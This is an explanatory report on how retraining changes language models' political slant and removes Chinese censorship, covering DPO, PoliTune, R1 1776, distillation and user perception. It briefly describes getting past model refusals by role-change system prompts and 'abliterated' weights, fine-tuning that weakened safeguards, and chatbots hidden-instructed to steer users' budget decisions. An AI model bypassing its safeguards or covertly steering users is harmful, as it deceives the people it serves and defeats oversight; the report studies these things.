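LoRA makes derivative models easy to share, because the trainer can publish the small matrices separately and others can add them to the original weights. It also seems sufficient for large political changes. In *PoliTune* (2024), Agiza, Mostagir and Reda used rank-16 LoRA to push Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to the left and to the right on a single Nvidia A40 graphics processor.

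The right-leaning dataset came from Truth Social, a social network with a mostly conservative audience, and the left-leaning one from Democratic communities on Reddit. A larger Llama model filtered the posts and wrote a matching instruction for each, which produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right), and Llama scored close to 20 after right-leaning training. The scores are based on only five prompts, all direct questions about the model's ideology, the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders.

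Training on social media posts also introduced flaws into the models' answers. A Mistral model trained on the left-leaning posts described itself as a libertarian and ended its answer with the stray words "can't afford it". Agiza and colleagues got more coherent answers by having the larger Llama model write pairs of new examples that took opposite positions.

### Preferred and rejected answers

Training on example answers makes them more likely, but doesn't directly make the alternatives less likely. As *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) explains, a model can give high probability to both a good answer and a bad one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore trains the model on the contrast between them. For each pair, the loss is

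loss = −log σ(β[log π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer (the winner) and y_l is the rejected answer (the loser).
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training.
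- β is a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to the reference model.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- log is the natural logarithm.

The first fraction measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The logarithm of the first minus the logarithm of the second measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The logistic function turns this difference, multiplied by β, into a probability that the preferred answer would be chosen over the rejected one. The loss is small when that probability is close to 1.

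The formula comes from the older method of training with a reward model, in which the main model learns to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. For a model that strikes this balance perfectly, the reward r for an answer must be

r(x, y) = β log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, gives the probability that one answer beats another as σ of the difference between their rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out of the difference. This leaves the expression inside the DPO loss, so the trainer no longer needs a reward model.

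In one example from PoliTune's right-leaning data, the prompt is a request to analyze President Biden's effect on the American economy and society. The preferred answer describes "devastating consequences", and the rejected one describes positive ones. Agiza and colleagues set β to 0.1. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and their logarithms equal 0. The loss is therefore −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

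In an invented example, the model after some training is 7.4 times as likely as the frozen copy to write the preferred answer and one-twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The logarithms of these ratios are about 2 and −3, so the difference is 5. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.47. If the difference reaches 30, the loss is only 0.05 and the pair has little further influence on the training. Small changes per token can produce a difference of 30, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both answers are 100 tokens long, raising each token's probability by about 15 percent in the preferred answer and lowering it by about as much in the rejected one is enough.

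Because only the difference counts, the loss can also fall when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further, so DPO doesn't guarantee that the model will often write the preferred answer. Its effect also depends on the answers in each pair differing in the relevant way. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training with a popular general-purpose dataset changed political stances much less than the earlier training on examples had, because the dataset's preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed similar values. With DPO, the average share of each stance on abortion, immigration and climate change moved by no more than 13 percentage points. But a related method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 27 points using the same dataset. When the researchers made pairs with clearly opposed values, preference training could reshape the models' stances,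 though the result depended on the method.

PoliTune used pairs of clearly opposed responses, 2,800 for the right-leaning models and 2,300 for the left-leaning one. These were far fewer than the social media examples. The models moved in the intended directions on both GPT-4's scores and the Political Compass.

### Further pretraining

A trainer can also have the model predict ordinary text instead of training it on questions and answers, but this seems to be an inefficient way to change an assistant's politics. Agiza and colleagues found that training a model on unstructured posts shifted its Political Compass position less effectively than training it on posts with instructions attached.

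In Waight and colleagues' experiment, however, further pretraining on news articles clearly changed Llama 2's answers. The new post-training that followed may have helped the model express in conversation what it had learned. Another difference is that news reports are more coherent than social media posts. Neither experiment shows which difference matters more, but having to repeat post-training is a practical disadvantage for anyone who starts from a finished assistant.

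*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) shifted open models' political leanings without retraining them, by intervening in their internal computations while they ran.

### Training for even treatment

PoliTune and Rozado's models replaced one slant with another. Most people who complain about slant presumably want less of it. Training on conservative answers is an imprecise way to reduce it, because too little leaves the model on the left and too much moves it to the right of centre. Phan and colleagues instead rewarded a model for treating the two sides alike.

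Researchers trained the open-weight model Qwen3-14B with LoRA on about 1,000 prompts about subjects from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. The model wrote its own answers rather than copying examples. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored these answers, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Half the prompts asked how good or bad a particular position, policy or person was, and the model earned more for answering directly and substantively. The other half simply asked the model to write about a subject. For each of these, Gemini had already written one answer with a subtle left-wing spin and one with a subtle right-wing spin, and it judged where the new answer fell between them. The reward was

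reward = balance score × helpfulness score

The balance score was 4 for an answer in the middle, 2 for a slight slant and 1 for a strong one. The helpfulness score was 3 for a substantive answer, 1 for a hedging one and 0 for a broken one. The two scores were multiplied, so a balanced, substantive answer earned 12, a balanced but hedging answer earned 4, and a substantive but strongly slanted answer earned 3. Without the helpfulness score, the model could have earned full marks by hedging.

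Phan and colleagues then used a different judge, GPT-5.5, to score the model on their 1,000 pairs of requests, and also ran Anthropic's test of even-handedness:

| Measure | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after |
|---|---|---|
| Similar tone and framing for both sides | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% |

After training, all three of the model's results were higher than those of any leading commercial model that Phan and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Three other judges also ranked it first on the combined score for tone and helpfulness. This is impressive for a 14-billion-parameter model, but the rankings partly reflect what the researchers chose to reward. Despite its name, the second measure, "Helpfulness Consistency", is the average helpfulness of all the answers, so a model that declines equally to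 argue for either side gets a low score. The companies behind the commercial models may not want a model that argues any case on request.

Some of the test pairs also aren't natural counterparts. One matches systemic racism with rugged individualism, and some prompts ask how good each one is. A fair-minded writer would hardly answer both in the same tone. The midpoint used in training has a related weakness because it depends on Gemini's versions of left-wing and right-wing spin. If one version is more extreme, the trained model will learn a slanted idea of balance, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge.

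### Does the change reach untrained topics?

Retraining often changes a model's slant, sometimes in ways the trainer wouldn't want. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, the 200 economics answers used for training contained no party names, slurs or conspiracy theories, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks, but GPT-4.1 still shifted on subjects outside economics, such as criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.19 to the right after right-leaning training and 0.17 to the left after left-leaning training. Training on just 50 workplace-advice answers that described individual problems in systemic terms moved the model 0.15 to the left.

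Some retrained models gave extreme answers. One trained on right-leaning economics answers written in a conversational style attributed most of the racial gap in IQ scores to genetics, and one trained on left-leaning economics answers defended political violence. Graham and colleagues think the model infers what kind of person would give the training answers and then answers other questions as that person would.

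That explanation fits the direction of the average shifts but probably doesn't account for all of the extreme answers. The right-leaning economics model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts designed to draw out far-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts designed to draw out far-left views. A consistent conservative identity shouldn't make a model more receptive to the far left, so the fine-tuning may also have weakened the safeguards that OpenAI trained into GPT-4.1.

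The evidence that retraining changes a model's slant is weaker for open-weight models. When Graham and colleagues repeated the economics training on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B, the model shifted only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. The models or the training methods could explain the difference, since Gemma was trained with LoRA and OpenAI doesn't disclose exactly how its fine-tuning service works.

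Zhang, Yang and colleagues (*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, 2025) found larger spillovers in four open-weight Llama and Qwen models. They used a single graphics processor to fine-tune each model on one of six topics, such as crime or immigration, and then tested it on the others. The data came from an earlier project whose researchers had concluded that language models are "vulnerable to ideological manipulation" (USC Viterbi, *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?*). The size of the spillovers is uncertain. The test prompts asked for an answer with a political leaning and the grader could only choose between left and right, so a slight change in emphasis could count as a complete reversal.

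To limit the spillover, Zhang and colleagues identified the small parts of the network whose activity differed most between left-trained and right-trained copies on every topic, and froze them during fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced their measure of spillover from an average of 0.63 to 0.42, while the model's slant on the trained topic still shifted. Freezing randomly chosen parts didn't help. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as about 20 percent, apparently referring to the absolute difference of 0.21, which is about a third of the original spillover.

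A simpler remedy is to mix the political examples with an equal amount of general assistant data. When Graham and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1, only two of ten other subjects shifted significantly after right-leaning training. All ten still shifted after left-leaning training, but by about half as much as without the general data.

Spillover can also be useful, because someone who wants a model to be more even-handed in general can't write training examples for every dispute. Phan and colleagues' training improved results on a task quite unlike the training prompts, in which the model chose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from different groups. These choices reveal how much the model values each group's lives. Before training, its valuations of people with a particular political orientation and of moderates typically differed by a factor of about 28. Training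 reduced this to about 5, which is still far from equal.

### Rewording, ability and tone

A retrained model can do well on questions that resemble its training data but revert to its old slant when the wording changes. One of Phan and colleagues' five test templates, "Tell me how good X is", also appears in their training data. Anthropic's test uses substantially different prompts, so the improvement on that test is better evidence that the change survives rewording. But all these tests use single requests. Phan and colleagues suggest that similar training could also reduce accommodation, but they didn't try it, so nobody knows whether their Qwen model still adjusts its answers to conservatives and liberals.

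Different measures can also give different estimates of how much a model has changed. After Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 right-leaning economics training, another model scored its written answers as clearly further to the right. But its partisan score on the OpinionQA survey questions fell only from 0.05 to 0.01, which is still very slightly left of center.

Political fine-tuning seems to do little harm to general ability. All but one of Graham and colleagues' models stayed within one percentage point of the original GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The exception, trained on false claims about food safety, lost 16 points. Bhatia and colleagues found no decline on several standard tests of knowledge and reasoning after training their models on general-purpose examples. But the models that endorsed race science and political violence also kept their mathematics scores,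 so anyone publishing a politically retrained model would need to check its judgement and safety separately.

Whether retraining changes a model's positions or just its tone depends on what the training rewards. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT with ordinary chatbots. Both models took the intended side in their policy recommendations, their descriptions of public figures and their answers to political questionnaires. But training changed RightWingGPT's positions more clearly than its vocabulary. It used phrases typical of Republicans in Congress only slightly more than phrases typical of Democrats. Rozado suggests that this may be because the Republican phrases are rarer in everyday language.

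Consistency training had nearly the opposite result. It made Qwen write far more evenly about the two sides, but Qwen's own policy choices were still closer to Joe Biden's than to Mitt Romney's. Phan and colleagues had Qwen choose between pairs of American policy proposals and placed it on a scale with simulated politicians, on which Biden is at −9.4 and Romney at 9.5. The training moved Qwen from −8.1 to −5.0, the same position as Claude Opus 4.7.

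## Has retraining removed national censorship from open-weight models?

Retraining has removed nearly all refusals from some Chinese models, at least in the retrained versions that their developers tested. It has a weaker record of removing the Chinese government's framing of events, partly because fewer developers have tested for it. Companies and experienced specialists built the best-known retrained models, so most people rely on others to make one.

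### R1 1776

In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776, named for the year of the Declaration of Independence. On the model's page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity describes it as a version of R1 without Communist Party censorship that reasons as well as the original.

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* explains how Perplexity built the training data. Human experts identified about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to select 40,000 user prompts about them. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reports that the company included only prompts that users had explicitly given it permission to use. For each prompt, Perplexity produced a factual answer that began with the kind of step-by-step reasoning R1 normally writes, and then fine-tuned R1 on these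 examples.

eWeek describes the effect on a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 restated China's claim to the island and made no forecast. R1 1776 analysed the financial risks, including Chinese export bans and cyberattacks.

Perplexity tested both models on about 1,000 prompts, and human and AI judges rated whether the answers were evasive or censored. The original R1 gave such answers to about 85 percent of the prompts, R1 1776 to none, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model, to about 5 percent. The retraining hardly affected R1's other abilities. The largest drop was on a test of competition mathematics, from 80.96 to 79.8 percent.

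Microsoft confirmed the main result while promoting its own retrained R1, MAI-DS-R1, which it released in April 2025. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compares MAI-DS-R1, R1 1776 and the original R1 on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3 percent of them, R1 1776 answered 99.1 percent, and the original R1 answered less than half. Microsoft's automated judge rated R1 1776's answers as less satisfactory than MAI-DS-R1's. Hassan and colleagues think this is because some of R1 1776's answers followed a template and didn't quite address the question.

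Other tests were less favourable. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for topics a model refuses to discuss, instead of a fixed list of topics. They tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 at full precision, with each weight stored in 16 bits, and again after it was quantized, with each weight rounded to fit into 8 bits to make the model smaller and cheaper to run. The quantized model refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision model would discuss. It even refused to explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

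Customers of Perplexity's paid API had been getting the censored version. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but deployed the quantized one. The company fixed this by 8 April 2025.

Rounding could bring censorship back if retraining changed the weights only slightly. Suppose the rounded values are 0.01 apart and retraining moves a weight from 0.502 to 0.504. Both round to 0.50, so the change disappears. If this happens to enough weights, the rounded model will behave much like the model before retraining. Rager and colleagues didn't test whether this was the cause.

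*DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025), from the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, reports a different fault. When the researcher Alex Colville asked R1 1776 in Chinese about Taiwanese identity, it answered that Taiwan had been "an inalienable part of China since ancient times", as if nobody had retrained it. Colville calls this research preliminary. He also did the test in March, before Perplexity fixed its interface, so he may have been using the quantized model. But his result shows why Microsoft's 99.1 percent isn't enough to establish that the model is free of Chinese government influence, because a response that recites the official position can still count as an answer.

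Some people object to the whole project. Deng0111 argued in *Ethical issue(s)*, a thread on the discussion page for Perplexity's model, that trying to define something controversial is itself a bias. The thread also includes a complaint, made without evidence, that a small foreign team was using Wikipedia and CNN as its sources for Chinese history. One reply was that 1989 happened, and another was that Perplexity could train the model to say the moon is made of cheese if it wanted to.

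The objection is weak on Tiananmen, because the original model refused to discuss a well-documented event. It is stronger on Taiwan's political status, where almost any answer favours one side's framing. Perplexity's figures can't show whether the objection is right, because its judges were looking for evasion and censorship, and a model that had replaced a pro-Beijing slant with a pro-Washington one could have got a perfect score.

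### Models retrained for other purposes

Many companies that retrain Chinese models aren't trying to change their politics. Japanese companies often build on Alibaba's Qwen models because they are good at Japanese and their licence allows commercial use. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) tested four Japanese derivatives of Qwen, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama. They asked each model 300 questions in simplified Chinese, taken from a collection that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published for testing compliance with China's AI rules. They then searched the answers for apologies, refusals and phrases such as "as an AI language model".

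The Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7 percent of the questions, the Japanese derivatives on 11.7 percent and the Llama models on 5.8 percent. Two of the four Japanese derivatives never refused or hedged, one did so on 11 percent of the questions, and the fourth did so on 35.7 percent, close to the Chinese average.

A refusal in this test isn't always censorship. One question asks how to use false information and inflammatory rhetoric to build support for Uyghur independence, and a model trained anywhere might decline to help with that. One of the Llama models had a refusal rate of 21.3 percent. The wording of the answers is better evidence of censorship. A Japanese derivative answered the Uyghur question by calling the independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Another, asked about Taiwan, cited China's constitution and called the island an inseparable part of China.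 It's hard to see why a Japanese company would have taught its model to say either.

The search for set phrases would miss a model that gave the official line without apologising, so Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers. They concluded that two of the four models had lost much of Qwen's political character. They couldn't explain why only two had, since all four had been further pretrained on Japanese text. The companies may have started from different versions of Qwen. Ito and Takaguchi don't name the four models, and the Qwen models they tested had rates from 29.7 to 67 percent, so readers can't calculate how much each derivative had changed. They also asked only in Chinese, so their test doesn't show how often a Japanese speaker would see such answers.

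NurAI is a more ambiguous case. The Malaysian company Zetrix built this chatbot for Muslims on DeepSeek's technology and launched it in August 2025. It gives guidance based on Islamic law in Malay, Indonesian, Arabic and English, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Zetrix unveils AI chatbot for Muslims with DeepSeek’s knowhow* (2025). The government of Guangxi, in China, had brought the two companies together, and DeepSeek sent a team to help. Malaysia's deputy prime minister said at the launch that the chatbot should be a basis for "shaping the thinking of the community", according to Bernama, the national news agency.

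China Media Project asked NurAI three times about human rights in Xinjiang, and each answer repeated a version of Beijing's position. One answer, in Malay, reported the Chinese government's view that the allegations were the "biggest lie of the century". On other questions about China, the chatbot sometimes gave the official line and sometimes an international one. Zetrix seems to have paid much more attention to religion. When China Media Project asked how to protect the rights of LGBT Malaysians, NurAI advised them to "draw closer to Allah" by reforming their sexual orientation.

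The answers about China may not have come from DeepSeek's weights. NurAI's answers about China's human rights reputation kept citing an article from Indonesia's Antara news agency, which has an agreement to exchange content with Chinese state media, so the slant could have come from its sources. By 11 December 2025, about two weeks after the earlier tests, the same question produced a much more balanced answer that drew on CNN and Voice of America. China Media Project suspects that somebody had corrected it. Zetrix could have done that by changing the sources or the system prompt, without retraining.

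### Training against framing

Eric Hartford, the chief scientist of Lazarus AI, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models in several sizes in an attempt to remove both refusals and framing. Featherless' *ReAligned-Qwen3.5-27B* (2026) dates the 27-billion-parameter version to March 2026. Hartford describes the method on the page for a smaller version, Lazarus AI's *ReAligned-Qwen3.5-2B*.

Hartford first trained a classifier on about 1.5 million examples to judge whether an answer has a Chinese government framing or an international one. He then had the original Qwen answer prompts on a wide range of sensitive topics and threw out the prompts it already answered acceptably, which kept the training focused on questions where Qwen refused or took the government's side.

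The model was then fine-tuned with LoRA on example answers to the remaining prompts. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the classifier rewarded answers with an international framing. Hartford added rewards for coherent writing and for refusing harmful, nonpolitical requests.

On Hartford's benchmark, the share of biased answers fell from 84.2 to 4.1 percent, close to GPT-4o's 3.1 percent. For what he calls soft censorship, it fell from 81.4 to 3.8 percent. This result is more ambitious than Perplexity's because the benchmark is supposed to count a fluent answer that follows the official line as a failure. But Hartford also designed the reward, and a model can learn to satisfy a classifier without becoming fairer, so he recommends further human evaluation. He also warns that the model's behaviour may vary between languages, which was a problem for R1 1776.

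Hartford is more open than Perplexity about the values involved. He aims for what he calls "International Institutional Consensus", based on sources such as academic research, international reporting and human rights documentation. He acknowledges that the model may overcorrect towards Western institutions' framing, and that others could use the same method to push a model in a different direction. This largely concedes Deng0111's point. But even if its framing is Western, a model that discusses the evidence on Xinjiang is more useful than the original Qwen, which won't discuss it.

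### Distilling DeepSeek into an American model

A company can also use a Chinese model without running it, by making it the "teacher" in distillation, where a "student" model learns from the teacher's answers or corrections. Companies do this to get a small model that is good at one job, and some worry that the student will also pick up the teacher's censorship.

In 2026, CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, tested whether distillation transfers censorship from one model to another. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the experiment in a forum post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash and the student was GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. CTGT trained the student on financial problems unrelated to China, then tested both models with 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere,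 such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. The pairing separates censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities.

Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with human ones. On the main political pairs, the teacher, DeepSeek, was heavily censored, with an average gap of 45 points between its answers about China and those about other countries. The students' gaps were within one point of the original GPT-OSS's, so they had inherited none of this censorship.

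DeepSeek's gap probably isn't an artefact of the scoring. In a similar test, *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests involving harmless claims but only 18 percent of those involving claims critical of China. CTGT ran the weights itself after a hosting service blocked some of the prompts, so the service's filters can't explain the 45-point gap.

Several commenters on Gorlla's post thought the result was obvious because the training data contained nothing about China. Gorlla replied that this was the point of the experiment. Earlier research on "subliminal learning" had shown that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) also found that unwanted behaviour can pass from a teacher to a student trained only on harmless data. But the experiments with numbers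 worked only when teacher and student came from the same model family. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS come from different families, so Gorlla expected the result.

The result is reassuring for a bank that wants to use DeepSeek to improve an American model's arithmetic. It is much less informative about distilling DeepSeek into Qwen, which Gorlla considers the most likely way for censorship to spread and plans to test next. The training was also small, with fewer than 200 examples at each stage, according to a passage from CTGT's paper that one critic quoted. A student model trained on DeepSeek's answers about history could learn the censorship from those answers.

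CTGT started with an uncensored American model and showed that one kind of contact with a censored model had left it unchanged. Semafor reported the experiment as evidence that censorship in Chinese models can be undone, but CTGT didn't remove anything from DeepSeek.

### What retraining misses

Retraining usually removes the behaviour that the people doing it looked for and trained against, but the model may keep behaviour that nobody tested. Its answer to a question unlike any of the training examples changes only if the training generalises to that question.

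Perplexity built its data around topics that China censors, which is a good way to find refusals. But the Chinese government also guides discussion of subjects it allows, such as natural disasters, and Colville found that the original R1 treated official figures on these as infallible. A list of banned topics could easily leave out such subjects, and a test based on the same list wouldn't reveal the omission.

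Most, but not all, of the cases fit this pattern. Two of the Japanese models lost Qwen's refusals even though there's no sign that their makers tried to remove them. The quantized R1 1776 refused to discuss Tiananmen, which must have been one of the first topics on Perplexity's list. The company had trained against this refusal but tested a different copy of the model.

Retraining can also add new restrictions. Microsoft trained its model on 350,000 examples about blocked topics and 110,000 about safety and when to refuse. The resulting model discussed Chinese politics but wouldn't print the lyrics of "Piano Man" or explain how thieves steal particular cars, both of which R1 1776 did. A user who downloads a retrained model gets its maker's priorities, including any unrelated to censorship.

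*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) seems right that R1's censorship is neither "a thin detachable mask on a neutral core" nor part of the model's essence. Refusals are fairly easy to remove because the model has usually learned the answer and was trained not to give it. Framing is harder to remove if it comes from the pretraining text, and Hartford warns that retraining can't reliably recover a fact that the original model never learned. Nobody has published a test of framing for most derivatives, so how often it survives is unknown.

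### Who does the retraining?

The cost of retraining depends mostly on the size of the model. R1 1776 has 671 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, so the weights alone take up about 1,340 gigabytes, or the memory of 17 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Full fine-tuning needs several times as much memory. Microsoft's announcement lists 21 people for post-training and evaluating MAI-DS-R1, and another 21 for computing, safety and release. Very few users could retrain a model on this scale.

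Smaller models are within reach of a skilled individual. Hartford's 35-billion-parameter model takes up 70.2 gigabytes, and a quantized copy described in FriendliAI's *ReAligned Qwen3.5 35B A3B NVFP4* takes up 21.7, which suits a powerful workstation. The same page applies Hartford's evaluation to the smaller copy "unchanged", but somebody should check that after what happened to R1 1776. Rozado's right-wing model cost less than $300 to train, but building the data and finding out what still needs fixing often cost more than the computing. Hartford had to assemble 1.5 million examples for his classifier alone.

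Two shortcuts require much less skill. One commenter on Gorlla's post used a system prompt to tell DeepSeek V4 Pro that it was Claude and upheld freedom of speech, and it then discussed Tiananmen more than half the time. Others recommended "abliterated" models, whose makers have edited the weights to suppress refusals in general. One of these commenters reported that such a model will joke about China's leader and will also help with hacking tasks that the original refused. These are anecdotes, but they fit with the other evidence that refusals are the easier part of the censorship to remove. Neither method would correct an answer that the model already gives without refusing.

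Downloads suggest that derivatives reach far fewer people than the originals. Ito and Takaguchi found 19 Japanese derivatives of Chinese models, with 133,504 downloads in total by August 2025. Alibaba's models had 444 million, about 3,300 times as many. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it compares one country's derivatives with worldwide downloads of 333 models. R1 1776 was downloaded more often, with 57,030 downloads in a single month. The page for the 2-billion-parameter version of Hartford's model showed 38 downloads.

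Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use a model, however, since a company can download it once and serve millions of customers. Most people will probably use open-weight models through a company's product, sometimes without knowing it. For example, the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. Customers of a product like that can't retrain the model and may not be able to see its system prompt, so whether they get Chinese censorship depends on what the company did to the model before they started using it.

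Companies have made different choices. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to two versions of R1. The ordinary version diverged from a group of mostly Western models in all ten categories, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service didn't. The cause could be a change to the weights, a system prompt or something else that Amazon's customers can't see. Nvidia hosted R1 without retraining it, and in 2025 its version told Colville that Taiwan's return to China was an "unstoppable historical trend". Nvidia maintained that developers who used the model were responsible for adapting it.

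An Indian company that advertised its service as the country's first "sovereign" AI hadn't altered R1 either, and its answers suggested that disputed parts of the Himalayas belonged to China. Another Indian company, Ola, seems to have adapted the model with some care. Its version answered questions about China that the original refused, but when Colville asked it anything critical of Narendra Modi's government, it replied that the topic was beyond its abilities.

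Only a small number of people therefore have the hardware, the skill and a reason to change a model's political slant themselves. Everyone else has to rely on someone to do it for them. This protects them less, because a company that removes one government's censorship can add another's, or can decide that the work isn't worth the money.

Retraining also has to be repeated as new models come out. DeepSeek replaced the original R1 in May 2025 with an update that, in Colville's tests, repeated official statements word for word much more often. R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 were both based on the older model. Perplexity had already withdrawn another product that combined R1's reasoning with searches of the Western internet. No provider on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hosted models, has offered Microsoft's version since 12 December 2025, eight months after its release (*MAI DS R1*, 2025).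 Hartford's page for Qwen3.5 already lists Qwen3.6, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 as the next models to retrain.

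## Do users notice a slant, and does it change their views?

Americans of both parties see a left lean in most chatbots when researchers show them the chatbots' answers and ask about slant. There is much less evidence that people notice the lean in ordinary use. In experiments, chatbots secretly instructed to take a side have changed people's views considerably, while chatbots behaving normally have had a small effect or none that researchers could detect.

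Users who don't notice a slant won't look for a retrained model or switch to a rival to avoid it. They also won't complain about it, so the company has little reason to retrain the model.

### Comparing answers side by side

The largest study of what people notice also produced the death penalty answers from Alibaba's and Google's models. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then compared the answers head to head, without knowing which models had written them, and made 180,126 judgements, or 18 each.

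Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. People perceived the strongest lean in OpenAI's models, four times that in Google's. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that individual models could differ even more. People saw a left lean in OpenAI's o3 on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. In Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, they saw a left lean on six topics, a right lean on three and no slant on 21.

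The Democrats' judgements are the most informative, because Democrats have less reason to complain about answers that favour their own party. A Republican who calls an answer left-wing may simply disagree with it. Most of the questions also concerned conflicts between values, so people probably weren't mistaking facts for slant. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later round with five major models, in which Democrats saw a left lean in three. Hall and his colleagues also found that language models are poor at predicting which answers people will consider biased, which is a problem for audits that use models as graders.

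The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and people saw less slant in them. The effect was largest among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the model. This is encouraging for such a simple remedy, but the study measured only perceived slant. Debevc and colleagues' centrist instruction mostly just softened Gemma's opinions, so telling a model to be neutral could make its slant harder to see without removing much of it.

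The head-to-head design also makes slant easier to see than it would be in ordinary use. It is obvious that the Alibaba answer leaves out deterrence when the answer next to it discusses the subject. A person at home sees only one answer and usually wants to learn about the death penalty rather than assess the chatbot. The study shows that people can recognise a slant when they look for one, but it does not show how often they look for one.

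### Reading one answer at a time

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* came closer to ordinary use because each participant rated a single answer on an issue without seeing an alternative. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's normal answers got an average approval of 0.72 from people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 from people on the conservative side. When the model was instructed to argue the liberal side, the scores were 0.75 and 0.47. Conservatives evidently recognised and disliked open advocacy, but the model's normal answers bothered them much less. Across all the models, only about 7 percent of ratings of normal answers were strongly negative.

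In this study, people's ratings of bias and fairness closely followed their approval, though approving of an answer isn't quite the same as noticing no slant. Participants also had to say whether each answer was biased, which would have made them more alert than usual. Some of the slant they noticed was in the wording. One person objected that Claude had called the opposing view on birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend". A missing argument is harder to notice, because the reader has to know the argument already.

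The most direct evidence of how users ordinarily see ChatGPT's politics is a side result from a study of persuasion, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). The researchers asked participants about ChatGPT's politics after the participants had discussed economic policy with it. Most of those who had been told nothing about bias had no strong opinion, although Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

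Users may also miss a slant because models adapt to their stated politics. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' answers shift far to the right when users say they are conservative. Conservatives who have mentioned their politics may therefore never see the left-leaning answers that auditors see, and may conclude that complaints about slant are exaggerated.

### Chatbots with instructions to take a side

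In most experiments on influence, researchers give the chatbot a slant themselves. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk with a version of GPT-3.5 that had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it.

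People shifted their budgets towards the chatbot's political slant even when it differed from their own. Democrats who talked with the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. About half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, so some were looking for guidance.

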